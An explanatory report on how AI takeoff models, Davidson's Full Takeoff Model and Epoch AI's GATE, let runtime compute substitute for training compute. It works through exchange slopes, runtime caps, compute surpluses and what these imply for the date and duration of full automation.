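# How AI takeoff models trade training compute against runtime compute

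## Training compute, runtime compute and what a takeoff model calculates

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from being able to do a modest share of human intellectual work to being able to do all of it. Takeoff models simulate that period by projecting how much computation developers will put into AI, how much work the resulting systems could take over, and how much that work speeds up the next round of AI development. Tom Davidson presented one such model, the Full Takeoff Model (FTM), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving). The research institute Epoch AI wrote the FTM's code and later built its own model, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which it described in *GATE* (2025).

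Both models tie what AI can do to compute, and both let runtime compute partly substitute for training compute. A system from a smaller training run can make up some of the difference by computing for longer on each task. How much it can make up is uncertain, but it matters because this substitution could allow full automation before anyone has carried out the enormous training run it would otherwise require.

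### Fixed costs and running costs

Training compute is the computation developers use once, to produce an AI model. During training, a program adjusts billions or trillions of numerical parameters until the model performs well on its training data. Runtime compute, which many sources call inference compute, is the computation they use each time the finished model does some work. The unit for both is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Because the numbers are so large, forecasters usually count in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, so 3 OOMs is a factor of 1,000.

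Once a model is trained, its owner can copy the parameters to any number of machines without training again. *GATE* therefore treats training as a fixed cost, much like research and development, and runtime as a cost incurred with every use.

Runtime compute can also improve the quality of work. If a chess engine gets ten times as long for its move, the same program searches further ahead, evaluates more positions and usually plays better. Similarly, a developer can have a language model write a hundred solutions to a problem and submit the best one, which helps most where a computer can check the solutions automatically. A weaker system with more runtime compute may therefore match a stronger system with less. A takeoff model has to quantify how much runtime compute the weaker system needs and at what point adding more stops helping.

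### From a training run to automated tasks

Algorithms improve, so the same number of operations achieves more each year. Takeoff models handle this with effective compute: physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, in units of eFLOP. If developers in 2025 need only a tenth of the operations that 2020 methods would have needed for the same result, each physical FLOP in 2025 counts as ten eFLOP on a 2020 baseline. The size of the largest training run is then a product of three things:

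effective training compute = dollars spent on the run × FLOP per dollar × eFLOP per FLOP

This is a drastic simplification. It represents every kind of algorithmic progress with one multiplier and leaves out the supply of data, as both Davidson and Epoch AI acknowledge. But it puts today's systems and hypothetical ones on a single scale.

The most important point on that scale is the AGI training requirement, which is the effective compute needed to train AGI without any help from extra runtime compute. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do all the tasks in the model. The requirement is unknown, but Davidson's median guess is 10^36 eFLOP on 2020 algorithms, some 300 billion times the largest training run he knew of when he wrote. He got this figure by adding one OOM to the central estimate in Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which these takeoff models extend.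 Bio Anchors estimated when growing training runs and improving algorithms would together reach such a threshold. It didn't include a tradeoff between training and runtime compute, so extra runtime compute could not make up for a shortfall in training.

A takeoff model must also cover what happens before the threshold is reached. Davidson divides cognitive work into small tasks, such as proofreading a document or checking a proof, and weights each by what people earned from doing it in 2020. He counts AI as able to do a task if organisations could profitably fit it into their workflow with less than a year of engineering and reorganisation, which excludes feats that work only in a demonstration. In his model, harder tasks require larger training runs.

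The effective FLOP gap is the number of OOMs of effective training compute between AI that can do about 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them. Davidson's best guess is 4 OOMs, with 20% of tasks becoming possible at 10^32 eFLOP and the last ones at 10^36, but he finds anything from 1 to 8 plausible. The evidence is limited, and it supports both larger and smaller gaps than his best guess. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 300 times the training compute of GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about 5 OOMs. The relation between brain size and ability in humans and other animals suggests a gap of about 2. *GATE* adopts the idea but measures the gap from the point where automation first rises above its initial level, so a "FLOP gap" of 4 means something slightly different in the two models.

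With these pieces in place, the models run in a loop:

1. The largest training run grows, and the AI that comes out of it can do more tasks.
2. People move to the tasks that AI cannot do. If AI takes over half of all tasks, human workers can put twice the effort into each of the others, and total output can at least double.
3. The same thing happens inside hardware and software research, so chips and algorithms improve faster.
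4. Higher output and better prospects bring more investment. Dollars, FLOP per dollar and eFLOP per FLOP all rise more quickly, and the next training run is larger again.

Davidson's simulations suggest that AI crosses the gap about 2.5 times as fast with this feedback as it would through human effort alone. In the FTM, investment follows preset growth rates that jump once the world "wakes up" to AI's value, whereas in GATE an imaginary planner chooses investment to get the most out of consumption over time.

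### A date and a duration

Such a simulation produces two results that people often confuse. The timeline is the calendar date of full automation. Takeoff duration is the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate 100%. Epoch AI's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* lists them as separate aims and reports a median date of 2045 and a median duration of 3.6 years. Davidson's summary gives 2043 and 2.9 years.

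Takeoff duration is roughly the gap in effective compute divided by the rate at which effective compute grows. Davidson calculates this by hand in his slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* Over the preceding decade, the effective compute of the largest training run had grown by about 1 OOM a year: 0.5 from spending, 0.4 from algorithms and 0.1 from cheaper hardware. During takeoff he expects 1.3 OOMs a year, with less from spending (0.3) but more from algorithms (0.8) and hardware (0.2), because AI would be helping with the research. At that rate, a gap of 3.5 OOMs takes a little under three years to cross.

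A change that lengthens takeoff can also bring full automation sooner. If the AGI training requirement stays fixed and the gap widens, AI that can do 20% of tasks arrives earlier and has longer to speed up research before full automation. Davidson estimates in a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, that shortening takeoff by two years, with the AGI requirement fixed, delays full automation by about three years. "Faster AI progress" is therefore ambiguous, since it could mean a shorter takeoff or earlier full automation. Runtime compute can also affect the date and the duration differently. If it makes the 20% and 100% milestones easier by the same number of OOMs, both arrive earlier, but the time between them may hardly change. If it helps mainly with the hardest tasks, takeoff also gets shorter.

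AI "could automate" a share of tasks only if the model is capable enough and there is also enough runtime compute to run it at the scale of the human workforce. Both conditions apply at the start and the end of takeoff. In his full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson imagines AI that can do half of all cognitive tasks in a world with only enough runtime compute for one copy. That AI could not automate half the economy. If people write a billion emails a day, replacing them at that task takes enough copies to write more than a billion a day.

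How often the second condition is the binding constraint depends on how hard AGI is to train. Davidson assumes that one AGI needs 10^16 FLOP per second, or about 3 × 10^23 FLOP over a year. The 10^36 FLOP used to train it could therefore run about 3 trillion copies for a year. (Davidson's own figure, which involves further assumptions, is about 10 trillion.) If training took only 10^28 FLOP, the same calculation would give about 30,000 copies, far too few to make up a workforce. A high training requirement therefore implies a vast surplus of runtime compute in the years before anyone meets that requirement. Someone would probably find a use for the surplus, most obviously by letting weaker models think for longer.

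### The curve of equal performance

The trade-off is easiest to see on a graph with training compute on the vertical axis and runtime compute per task on the horizontal axis, where each step along either axis is a factor of ten. A curve joining all the combinations that give the same performance falls from left to right. At the upper left is a heavily trained model that answers quickly, and at the lower right is a lightly trained model that reaches the same standard by computing for much longer. Curves further from the origin represent better performance.

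Three quantities describe the curve.

- The exchange slope is the number of OOMs of runtime compute needed to replace one OOM of training compute at equal performance. GATE writes it *m*.
- The runtime cap is the largest factor by which extra runtime compute can still improve performance. GATE writes it ι_max. Beyond the cap the curve goes flat, and only more training helps.
- The training saving is the number of OOMs of training compute that runtime compute can replace at most. It follows from the other two:

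training saving = runtime cap in OOMs ÷ exchange slope

*GATE* works through an example with a slope of 2 and a cap of 100. The cap limits the increase in runtime compute to 2 OOMs, which at a slope of 2 can replace at most one OOM of training compute. A model trained with 10^30 eFLOP can then do tasks that would normally require 10^31, if it uses 100 times the usual runtime compute. With only ten times the usual runtime compute, it gains half an OOM and can do tasks that would normally require about 3 × 10^30. It can't do a task that requires 10^32, however long it runs. With the same cap and a slope of 1, runtime compute could replace 2 OOMs of training compute, just enough for the model to do that task.

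A model that uses a hundred times as much runtime compute on each task can do only a hundredth as many tasks on the same hardware. Substituting runtime compute for training compute therefore makes the first condition for automation (a capable model) easier to meet and the second (enough copies) harder. This is worthwhile if there is enough hardware to run trillions of copies, but may be useless if there is only enough for thousands. GATE's planner can reserve the extra runtime compute for the tasks that need it.

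Actual models can be placed on such a curve. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares models on GPQA-diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. One model needed 111,300 tokens (word fragments) to reach a given score, and a model with a tenth of its training compute needed 1.6 million to match it. That is about 14 times as many tokens, or 1.2 OOMs, although MIRI gives it as 1.4. The exchange slope is therefore 1.2 if tokens are used as a stand-in for runtime compute. But a model from a smaller training run usually uses less compute per token, in which case the slope in FLOP would be lower.

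Developers can also make the opposite trade, using more training compute to reduce runtime compute. An Epoch AI article on the economics of training once and deploying many copies gives the example of a developer that uses 10^26 FLOP to train a model and another 10^26 to run it. The developer could double its output by using an extra 10^26 FLOP to run twice as many copies, or by using it to train a better model that produces the doubled output with the original runtime compute. This trade works only over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude, before the returns decline.

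Sources state the slope in opposite directions. *GATE* says that 1 to 2 OOMs of runtime compute replace about one OOM of training. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* says that one more OOM of runtime compute often helps as much as 0.5 to 1 OOM of pre-training, the main phase of training. These ranges are reciprocals, and both works cite the same 2023 analysis by Villalobos and Atkinson. In the example above, entering 0.5 instead of 2 would give a training saving of 4 OOMs instead of 1, a thousandfold error in the apparent size of the training run needed for full automation. The exchange slope in this report follows GATE's direction, so a higher number always means that it takes more runtime compute to replace an OOM of training.

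## The exchange in the Full Takeoff Model

In the FTM, automating a task requires a capable enough model and enough runtime compute. Each task has its own training requirement, measured in eFLOP, and its own runtime requirement, which is the compute needed to match one human worker.

With the exchange on, AI from a smaller training run can still do the task by using more runtime compute. If the exchange is switched off, no amount of runtime compute can make up for a shortfall in training compute.

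### What a training shortfall costs at runtime

Davidson's central estimates in the *Takeoff speeds report* are that AI that can do 20% of tasks requires 10^15 FLOP per second to run and AGI requires 10^17. The spread is 2 OOMs, compared with 4 OOMs for training, and he gives two reasons for the difference. A model that uses ten times as much compute to run typically takes about 100 times as much to train, because a larger model needs both more data and more operations per piece of data. Some tasks may also require training in which the AI works for a long time before it gets any feedback, which increases training compute but not runtime compute.

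The 100-to-10 relation is different from the exchange. It compares models of different sizes that all run normally, and the larger ones perform better. The exchange holds performance constant and specifies how much extra runtime compute a weaker model needs to match a stronger one.

With a constant exchange slope, the runtime requirement of a task rises like this when the largest training run falls short:

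adjusted runtime requirement = normal runtime requirement × (training requirement ÷ largest training run)^slope

The rule holds only for shortfalls up to the training saving. Davidson's published summary describes the exchange in words and examples, without an equation, so the rule is the constant-slope version of his description.

The hardest task requires 10^36 eFLOP for training and 10^17 FLOP per second for running. If the largest training run so far is 10^35 eFLOP, matching one worker takes 10^18 FLOP per second at a slope of 1 and 10^19 at a slope of 2. Hardware that could have run a billion AGIs at 10^17 FLOP per second each can then replace 100 million or 10 million workers, respectively. A task with a training requirement of 10^32 eFLOP is unaffected, because the largest run already exceeds it.

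Runtime compute is also most likely to run short on the last few tasks. These tasks have the most workers to replace, because people move to them as other work is automated, and the highest runtime requirements before any adjustment. With the same slope, there may be enough runtime compute to automate a task halfway up the scale but not one at the top.

The exchange also means that full automation can come before AGI, because Davidson reserves "AGI" for AI that can do all tasks without trading runtime compute for training compute. The two milestones would otherwise nearly coincide. In his best-guess scenario with the exchange on, full automation would come before anyone had carried out a training run of 10^36 eFLOP.

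Users of Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model* code repository set a conservative, a best-guess and an aggressive value for each parameter in a separate spreadsheet. Neither the repository's readme nor Davidson's summary lists these values for the slope or the cap. Davidson refers readers to the playground for his preferred inputs and his reasons for them. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the playground as a web page where anyone can enter parameters and watch the results change.

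Epoch AI and Davidson describe the three values differently. Epoch AI's readme says they are the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of a distribution. In Davidson's account of his 10,000 simulations, the conservative and aggressive values are the ends of the range. Half the draws fall between the conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the aggressive value. The difference matters for a parameter like the cap because, on Davidson's account, none of the simulations cover the possibility that runtime compute can replace more training than his aggressive value allows.

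He also describes the cap differently from GATE. His list of influential parameters, where the cap comes seventh for takeoff speed, describes it as how far longer thinking can reduce the training requirement for full automation. This limits the training saving, whereas GATE's ι_max limits the runtime multiplier. The two limits are the same number of OOMs at a slope of 1, but at a slope of 2, a limit of 2 OOMs on the training saving corresponds to a runtime cap of 4 OOMs, so anyone moving a value between the models has to convert it.

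### Ten trillion AGIs

Davidson's main argument for the exchange is that a high training requirement implies a surplus of runtime compute. His figure of about 10 trillion AGIs assumes, among other things, that training takes 10^36 FLOP and running each one takes 10^16 FLOP per second.

A person who works eight hours a day on 250 days a year works for 7.2 million seconds. An AGI running at 10^16 FLOP per second would use 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP in that time. Training uses about 14 trillion times as much compute, or 13 orders of magnitude more, so the compute for one training run could run the AGI for about 14 trillion work-years.

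Converting work-years to the number of copies running at once also requires knowing how long training took. The *Takeoff speeds report* shows this step in a smaller example, in which developers train AGI with 10^32 eFLOP over four months, then use 10% of the same hardware to run AGIs at 10^16 FLOP per second each. Four months is about 10 million seconds, so the hardware performs about 10^25 operations per second. A tenth of that runs 100 million AGIs. If training instead takes 10^36 eFLOP and all of the hardware runs AGIs, the number is 10 trillion. The lower figure of about 3 trillion comes from spreading the same operations over a full year.

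The runtime requirement of 10^16 in this argument is a tenth of the full report's central estimate of 10^17. With the higher figure, the hardware still runs 1 trillion AGIs, more than a hundred for every person alive, so the argument still holds. In software research, AGIs would outnumber people by even more, since Davidson estimates that tens of thousands of people work on software for the most advanced AI.

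The surplus is an argument for the exchange because it builds up before AGI exists. When the largest run reaches 10^34 eFLOP, the same four-month calculation gives enough runtime compute for 100 billion AGIs, and developers give up very little by letting a weaker model think for a hundred times as long.

The surplus also grows during takeoff. Under the full report's runtime requirements, the hardware behind a 10^32 run could operate 10 billion copies of an AI that does 20% of tasks, and the hardware behind a 10^36 run could operate 1 trillion AGIs. The number of copies rises a hundredfold while the number of workers to replace rises about fivefold, so more spare compute is available for the hardest tasks than was available for the first 20%, unless the cap binds first.

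Much of the surplus depends on using a single unit for training and running AI, which assumes that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for both by the same factor. In a footnote to the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson acknowledges that the two factors could differ, for example if a new algorithm reduced only training compute. Suppose that by the time someone trains AGI, better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for training by a factor of 1,000 but haven't changed the compute needed to run it. The training run then takes 10^33 physical FLOP and uses 1,000 times less hardware. That hardware can run 10 billion AGIs instead of 10 trillion, which is still more than the human workforce but leaves much less compute for longer thinking.

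A lower training requirement shrinks the surplus too. Davidson also ran his simulations with a more aggressive distribution, in which the median AGI training requirement is about 10^31 eFLOP. The four-month calculation then gives 100 million AGIs, too few to replace all human workers even without a penalty for weaker models. If AGI is that easy to train, the exchange can still help automate AI research, which employs few people, but runtime compute is already the scarce input for the economy as a whole.

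Waiting time is another complication, because both conditions in the FTM concern only amounts of compute. A model can write a hundred candidate answers in parallel almost as quickly as one. But if it has to take a hundred times as many steps in sequence, a job that would take an AGI an hour takes about four days. That delay may be tolerable for a company replacing its accountants, but it's a bigger problem in research, where each result determines the next experiment.

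Two considerations in Davidson's full report point the other way. Hardware runs AI more efficiently than it trains it, which the calculation ignores, and AI can do some tasks with far less compute than a brain would use, as calculators do with arithmetic. None of this gives a precise number of copies, but with a training requirement near 10^36, it would take several unfavourable errors at once to remove the surplus. This is the strongest part of his case, and it shows that developers would have enough compute to give weaker models much more runtime. It doesn't show how much better the models would then perform, which the slope and the cap have to capture.

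### Two examples with different slopes

Davidson gives two numerical examples of the exchange. In the main text of his summary, developers make up for a training run 10 times smaller than AGI requires by giving the model 100 times the thinking time. They replace 1 OOM of training with 2 OOMs of runtime, so the exchange slope is 2.

In the other illustration, which is in a footnote, developers carry out a training run of 10^34 eFLOP, 100 times smaller than AGI requires. They run the resulting AI on enough compute for 100 billion AGIs and get the output of 1 billion. Each AGI's worth of output therefore takes 100 times the compute that a real AGI would use. This means 2 OOMs of runtime compute replace 2 OOMs of training compute, so the slope is 1.

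Davidson introduces both slopes with "perhaps", and neither is an estimate. Replacing two orders of magnitude of training compute takes 100 times the runtime compute at a slope of 1 and 10,000 times at a slope of 2.

Part of the discrepancy may come from the units. The footnote measures runtime in AGI copies, which is in effect FLOP. The main text measures it in thinking time, and a smaller model uses less compute for each moment of thought. A rule of thumb is that a model with 100 times the training compute takes 10 times the compute to run, so a model with a tenth of the training compute takes about a third as much to run. If that smaller model thinks for 100 times as long, it uses about 30 times the FLOP of an AGI working normally. The slope in FLOP is then 1.5, which halves the disagreement.

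To extend the footnote's calculation, suppose developers always have as much hardware for running AI as they used in a four-month training run. Each OOM by which the run falls short of 10^36 then divides their hardware by 10 and multiplies the runtime compute needed per unit of output by 10 at a slope of 1, or by 100 at a slope of 2.

| Largest training run (eFLOP) | AGIs the hardware could run | Output in AGI equivalents, slope 1 | Output in AGI equivalents, slope 2 |
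|---|---|---|---|
| 10^36 | 10 trillion | 10 trillion | 10 trillion |
| 10^35 | 1 trillion | 100 billion | 10 billion |
| 10^34 | 100 billion | 1 billion | 10 million |
| 10^33 | 10 billion | 10 million | 10,000 |

The 1 billion figure for a 10^34 run is Davidson's own example. The table does not apply the cap, which could rule out the lower rows.

Davidson judges that the exchange could reduce the training run needed for full automation by 1 to 3 OOMs, "possibly more". That would take 10 to 1,000 times the normal runtime compute at a slope of 1, and 100 to 1,000,000 times at a slope of 2. The evidence he mentions here comes from small experiments, such as OpenAI's finding that choosing the best of 100 solutions to a maths problem helped as much as using a model 30 times larger.

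Whether the hardware can deliver such a reduction depends on how much work there is to take over. Call the surplus the number of OOMs between the AGIs that the hardware behind a full-size run could operate and the AGIs needed for the job. Then:

largest possible reduction = the smaller of (runtime cap in OOMs ÷ slope) and (surplus ÷ (1 + slope))

The second term includes an extra 1 because a smaller training run comes with less hardware. If full automation takes the output of 1 billion AGIs, 10 trillion is a surplus of 4 OOMs. A slope of 1 then allows a reduction of 2 OOMs, and a slope of 2 allows about 1.3. Both reductions are towards the lower end of Davidson's range. A reduction of 3 OOMs would require a slope of about a third, which is more favorable than either of his examples.

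More hardware would help somewhat. Davidson expects the largest run to use about 10% of the world's AI compute a few years after investors recognize AI's value. If all the rest could be used to run AI, the surplus would rise to 5 OOMs and the possible reductions to 2.5 and about 1.7 OOMs. For the economy as a whole, the top of his range still looks optimistic unless the slope is below 1, even with a high cap, because hardware would run out before the cap was reached.

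For software research, by contrast, the table applies more or less directly. The *Takeoff speeds report* assumes that about 10% of the world's compute soon goes to running AIs that do this research, which is roughly the hardware used for the largest training run. Davidson estimates that the field has about 20,000 high-quality researchers. A run of 10^33 would yield 500 times as much work as those researchers do if the slope is 1, and about half as much as they do if it is 2. A reduction of nearly 3 OOMs is therefore possible at either slope, if the cap allows it.

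Fully automating software research takes more runtime compute in the simulations, because the FTM starts with 1.6 million people in software research in 2022 and lets the number grow. Davidson acknowledges that this is 10 to 100 times too many, but he also gives AGIs a one-off productivity advantage of about 60 times over human researchers, which roughly cancels the overcount. He reaches the same conclusion in the report, that with the exchange, spare runtime compute can fully automate software research much earlier. Earlier automation affects the rest of the FTM, since automated research improves algorithms faster and brings the next large training run forward.

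### From the draft to the published version

The FTM's default settings did not always include the exchange. Davidson released the report in January 2023, according to the Astral Codex Ten post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*. It was still a draft that March, when he presented it at an event described in GovAI's *Tom Davidson on What a Compute-centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. Open Philanthropy published its version on 27 June.

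An outside reviewer's comments on the draft, *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, describe the exchange as "currently turned off in the model". The reviewer wanted it turned on, with reasonable settings, because the FTM's results are very sensitive to it and there is a strong case that developers will make this trade. The reviewer gave this objection the highest severity rating in the review, the same rating as criticism of the evidence for the effective FLOP gap.

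The reviewer's point is a good one, because switching the exchange off is itself a strong assumption. It sets the training saving at zero, so a model slightly short of the requirement for a task gains nothing from any amount of extra runtime compute. Davidson didn't believe that. In the draft passage the reviewer quotes, he puts the exchange at "at least a few OOMs" on the empirical evidence, and finds theoretical support for continuing it more or less indefinitely. The reviewer saw no conflict between the evidence and the theory, having worked out a theoretical model in which the exchange stops after about 3 OOMs.

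Davidson added in the same passage that the empirical evidence supports a few OOMs but "no more without additional tricks". Researchers do find new tricks, and the FTM has no obvious way to represent them. Each simulation uses one value for the cap, and the FTM treats algorithmic progress as a multiplier on effective compute. If earlier methods stopped helping beyond a hundred times more runtime compute, a new method that let models make good use of a thousand times more would raise the cap itself. The reviewer raised a related worry about chain of thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The reviewer thought this looked like a qualitative advance that the usual measures of algorithmic efficiency miss, and that another such advance might bring full automation within a few years.

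By June 2023, the Full Takeoff Model included the exchange between training compute and runtime compute. In the published summary, Davidson names the use of abundant runtime compute as one of three reasons why his median date for full automation is 2043, rather than 2053 as in Bio Anchors. The longer *Takeoff speeds report* still presents the exchange as a variant for the section on sensitivity analysis and leaves it out of the basic rule for automating a task.

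Even within the summary, some results seem to leave out the exchange. A table of best-guess scenarios puts full automation in 2044 for a training requirement of 10^36, six years before the Bio Anchors date for the same requirement. Davidson attributes the shift mainly to AI speeding up research (about six years) and to faster growth in spending (about two), with some factors pulling the other way. He discusses the exchange only afterwards, saying that including it brings the best-guess date forward by about five years. Another five years would not fit within the six-year shift, so the 2044 date almost certainly leaves the exchange out, while the median of 2043 from the 10,000 simulations includes it. The one-year difference between the two dates does not measure the exchange's effect, because the simulations also vary all the other parameters.

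The same caution applies to another gap. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median date for full automation two years later than the one in Davidson's summary. If the exchange was on in one version and off in the other, that could explain the direction of the gap, but so could many other changes between versions. The description does not list the settings behind its medians.

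## The exchange in GATE

Davidson gives the values of the FTM's slope and cap only in the model's playground. Epoch AI's *GATE* gives the equations for the exchange between training and runtime compute, with a default and a range for every parameter, so readers can calculate the exchange's effect themselves. One equation determines which tasks AI can do, and another determines how much runtime compute each of those tasks takes.

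| Quantity | Default | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange slope, m | 2 | 1 to 4 |
| Runtime cap, ι_max | 10^5 | 10^3 to 10^7 |
| Lowest runtime requirement, easiest task (eFLOP a year) | 10^15 | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Rise in that requirement from the easiest to the hardest task (OOMs) | 9 | 7 to 11 |
| AGI training requirement (eFLOP) | 10^36.5 | 10^33 to 10^41 |
| Runtime compute available at the start of 2025 (eFLOP a year) | 10^28 | 10^27 to 10^29 |

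### Which tasks become feasible

GATE lines up every task in the economy, physical work included, from easiest to hardest and gives each a position *i* between 0 and 1. It also keeps a running total of the effective compute spent on training, C_T, as if the world had a single training run that never stopped. The capability of the best AI is then

capability = C_T × ι_max^(1/m)

GATE measures capability in eFLOP, the size of the training run that would perform equally well without any extra runtime compute. The exponent on runtime compute is 1/m because increasing runtime compute by one order of magnitude has the same effect as increasing training compute by 1/m orders of magnitude.

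Epoch AI uses a function, *f*, to convert capability into the share of tasks that are feasible to automate. Up to a threshold, the share stays at 10%, Epoch AI's estimate of what computers had automated before the simulation begins in 2025. Above the threshold, it rises by about 15 percentage points per OOM until it reaches 100% at the AGI training requirement. Epoch AI sets the threshold 55% of the way back, in OOMs, from the AGI training requirement to the largest training run at the start of 2025. It puts that run at 5 × 10^25 eFLOP, which is 10.8 OOMs below the AGI training requirement, so the threshold is about 10^30.6 eFLOP.

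With the default slope and cap, capability is 10^2.5 (about 316) times C_T, so the training compute needed for a given capability falls by 2.5 OOMs. Automation starts at a training run of 10^28.1 eFLOP instead of 10^30.6, and every task becomes feasible at 10^34 instead of 10^36.5. As far as feasibility goes, the exchange brings the start and end of takeoff forward but doesn't change the number of OOMs of training compute between them.

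### What a feasible task costs

GATE counts AI labour in digital workers. One digital worker does as much of a task as one person would, and the number of them on a task is the runtime compute the planner assigns to it divided by the task's runtime requirement. For the task at position *i*, with default values, that requirement is

runtime requirement = max(1, f⁻¹(i) ÷ C_T)^m × 10^(15 + 9i)

The term f⁻¹(i), the inverse of the graphed function, gives task i's training requirement, which is the lowest capability at which AI can do the task. The last factor is the least runtime compute AI can use to do the task, ranging from 10^15 eFLOP a year for the easiest task to 10^24 for the hardest.

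If the training run is at least as large as the task's training requirement, the multiplier is 1 and the task needs only its minimum runtime compute. If the run falls short of the requirement but capability is sufficient, the multiplier is the shortfall raised to the power *m*, the same constant-slope rule as in the FTM. If capability is also insufficient, GATE allows no runtime compute on the task and people have to do it.

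The hardest feasible task has a training requirement of C_T × ι_max^(1/m). Dividing by C_T and raising the result to the power *m* leaves the cap, ι_max. A task that has only just become feasible therefore needs exactly ι_max times its minimum runtime compute. The slope affects how small the training run can be, but not how much runtime compute the most demanding task needs when AI first becomes able to do it.

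The planner can choose any multiplier up to the cap, but it always chooses the cap, and the capability equation in Epoch AI's documentation uses ι_max directly. A higher multiplier doesn't increase the runtime compute needed for easy tasks, because each task's requirement depends on its own shortfall and not on the multiplier. With a training run of 10^34 eFLOP, reading a printed page takes the same compute whether the cap is 1 or 100,000. Raising the cap only adds options, and the planner can decline any that require too much runtime compute.

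That argument needs people to be free to keep doing tasks that AI can do only with a lot of compute. GATE's production equation allows this, because it adds human and digital workers together on every feasible task. But in an appendix on how the model is solved, Epoch AI states that the best allocation spreads people evenly over the tasks AI cannot do. This is true when digital workers need little runtime compute, but not when a single one would use more than the whole world had in 2025, which can happen at the default settings. If the solver follows the rule even then, a higher cap could move people off tasks that the planner lacks the compute to automate, and so have a downside after all.

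Epoch AI based the minimum requirements on two rough anchors. For the easiest task, it took an early program for recognising printed characters and assumed that it reads 20 characters a second all year. For the hardest, it took an estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second, about 3 × 10^22 a year, and raised it by a factor of 10 to 100 because the brain is so efficient.

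GATE agrees fairly well with the FTM on the hardest tasks. Its 10^24 eFLOP a year is about 3 × 10^16 eFLOP per second, a third of Davidson's figure for AGI. The two models differ far more on easy tasks. A task at the 20% mark takes about 2 × 10^9 eFLOP per second in GATE, some 500,000 times less than Davidson assumes for AI that can do 20% of tasks.

In GATE, the surplus of runtime compute shrinks during takeoff, whereas Davidson argues that it grows. Between the threshold and full automation, the training requirement rises by 5.9 OOMs and the minimum runtime requirement by 8.1. If runtime compute keeps pace with training compute, the number of digital workers it could run on the hardest feasible task falls about 150-fold, though some surplus remains at full automation.

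### Feasible at 10^34, but at what price?

When the training run reaches 10^34 eFLOP, it is still 2.5 OOMs short of the hardest task's training requirement. The task's runtime multiplier is then 10^5, so its runtime requirement for one digital worker is 10^24 × 10^5 = 10^29 eFLOP a year.

Epoch AI estimates that the world's supply of runtime compute in 2025 was 10^28 FLOP a year, enough to run a tenth of a digital worker at this task. A dollar of hardware bought about 10^18 FLOP a year in 2025, so one such worker would need $100 billion of hardware. In its announcement of *GATE*, Epoch AI says the default settings lead the planner to put nearly $20 trillion a year into AI development from the start, which it considers unrealistic. Even if all of that went to hardware at 2025 prices, one year's spending would buy enough to run about 200 of these workers.

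Nobody will have a training run of 10^34 eFLOP with 2025 hardware, so the fairer comparison is with the compute supply at the time. If compute triples every year and the planner divides it evenly between training and runtime, a year's runtime compute is about as large as the accumulated training run, or about 10^34 eFLOP. The table shows how much work this supply could do at five points along the line of tasks, if all of it went to that one task.

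| Position of task | Training requirement (eFLOP) | Minimum runtime requirement (eFLOP a year) | Multiplier | Actual runtime requirement (eFLOP a year) | Digital workers from 10^34 eFLOP a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10^33.2 | 10^19.5 | 1 | 10^19.5 | 300 trillion |
| 70% | 10^34.5 | 10^21.3 | 11 | 10^22.3 | 500 billion |
| 80% | 10^35.2 | 10^22.2 | 230 | 10^24.6 | 3 billion |
| 90% | 10^35.8 | 10^23.1 | 4,800 | 10^26.8 | 17 million |
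| 100% | 10^36.5 | 10^24 | 100,000 | 10^29 | 100,000 |

About 62% of tasks need no extra runtime compute at this point. The other 38% become feasible only through the exchange. Epoch AI's solver places digital workers at 20 points along the line of tasks, and across that 38% the runtime compute required rises more than tenfold from one point to the next.

Replacing GATE's workforce of 3.6 billion people, spread evenly across tasks, would take about 7 × 10^36 eFLOP a year, or 700 times the compute available. Nearly all of that would go to the last few per cent of tasks. But after a training run of 10^36.5 eFLOP, the same replacement would take less than 2 × 10^32 eFLOP a year, a tiny fraction of the compute that would then be available.

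An even spread of digital workers across tasks is only a benchmark, because GATE's planner would use fewer of them on tasks that need more compute per worker. The planner can't skip those tasks entirely, since tasks in GATE are complements and a shortage of one limits the value of the others. With the default setting for how easily tasks substitute for one another, and no people helping, a task that needs 100,000 times as much compute per worker gets about a thousandth as many workers and still uses about 90 times as much compute in total. People would be much cheaper than digital workers for the hardest tasks, so a sensible solution would keep people doing them.

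The gap closes quickly as the training run grows. Each tenfold increase in training compute cuts the runtime compute needed for the hardest task by a factor of 100 and, with the same even split, raises the supply by a factor of 10. The number of digital workers that could run at that task therefore rises a thousandfold, from 100,000 at 10^34 eFLOP to 100 million at 10^35. At about 10^35 eFLOP, runtime compute is enough to replace the whole workforce. The usable training saving is then roughly 1.5 OOMs instead of 2.5. If the planner gave runtime nine times as much compute as training, the saving would be about 1.9 OOMs.

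The hardest tasks are therefore feasible but need impractical amounts of runtime compute for about one OOM of training compute, or around a year at the rate Davidson gives for the past decade. This gap matters mostly for how people read GATE's results. The output labelled as the share of tasks automated is the graph *f*, which counts a task as soon as AI can do it, however much runtime compute it needs. It reaches 100% at 10^34. In the FTM, full automation also requires enough runtime compute to do the work, so a date taken from GATE's curve marks a weaker milestone.

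The problem is milder at the start of automation. With the full multiplier, one of the first new tasks takes about 10^21 eFLOP a year per digital worker, so even the 2025 supply could run some 10 million of them. With the exchange, there is enough compute to run the first automated tasks almost as soon as automating them is feasible, but not enough to run full automation until later. On these equations, the exchange could lengthen takeoff slightly if the end point is full automation with enough compute to run it.

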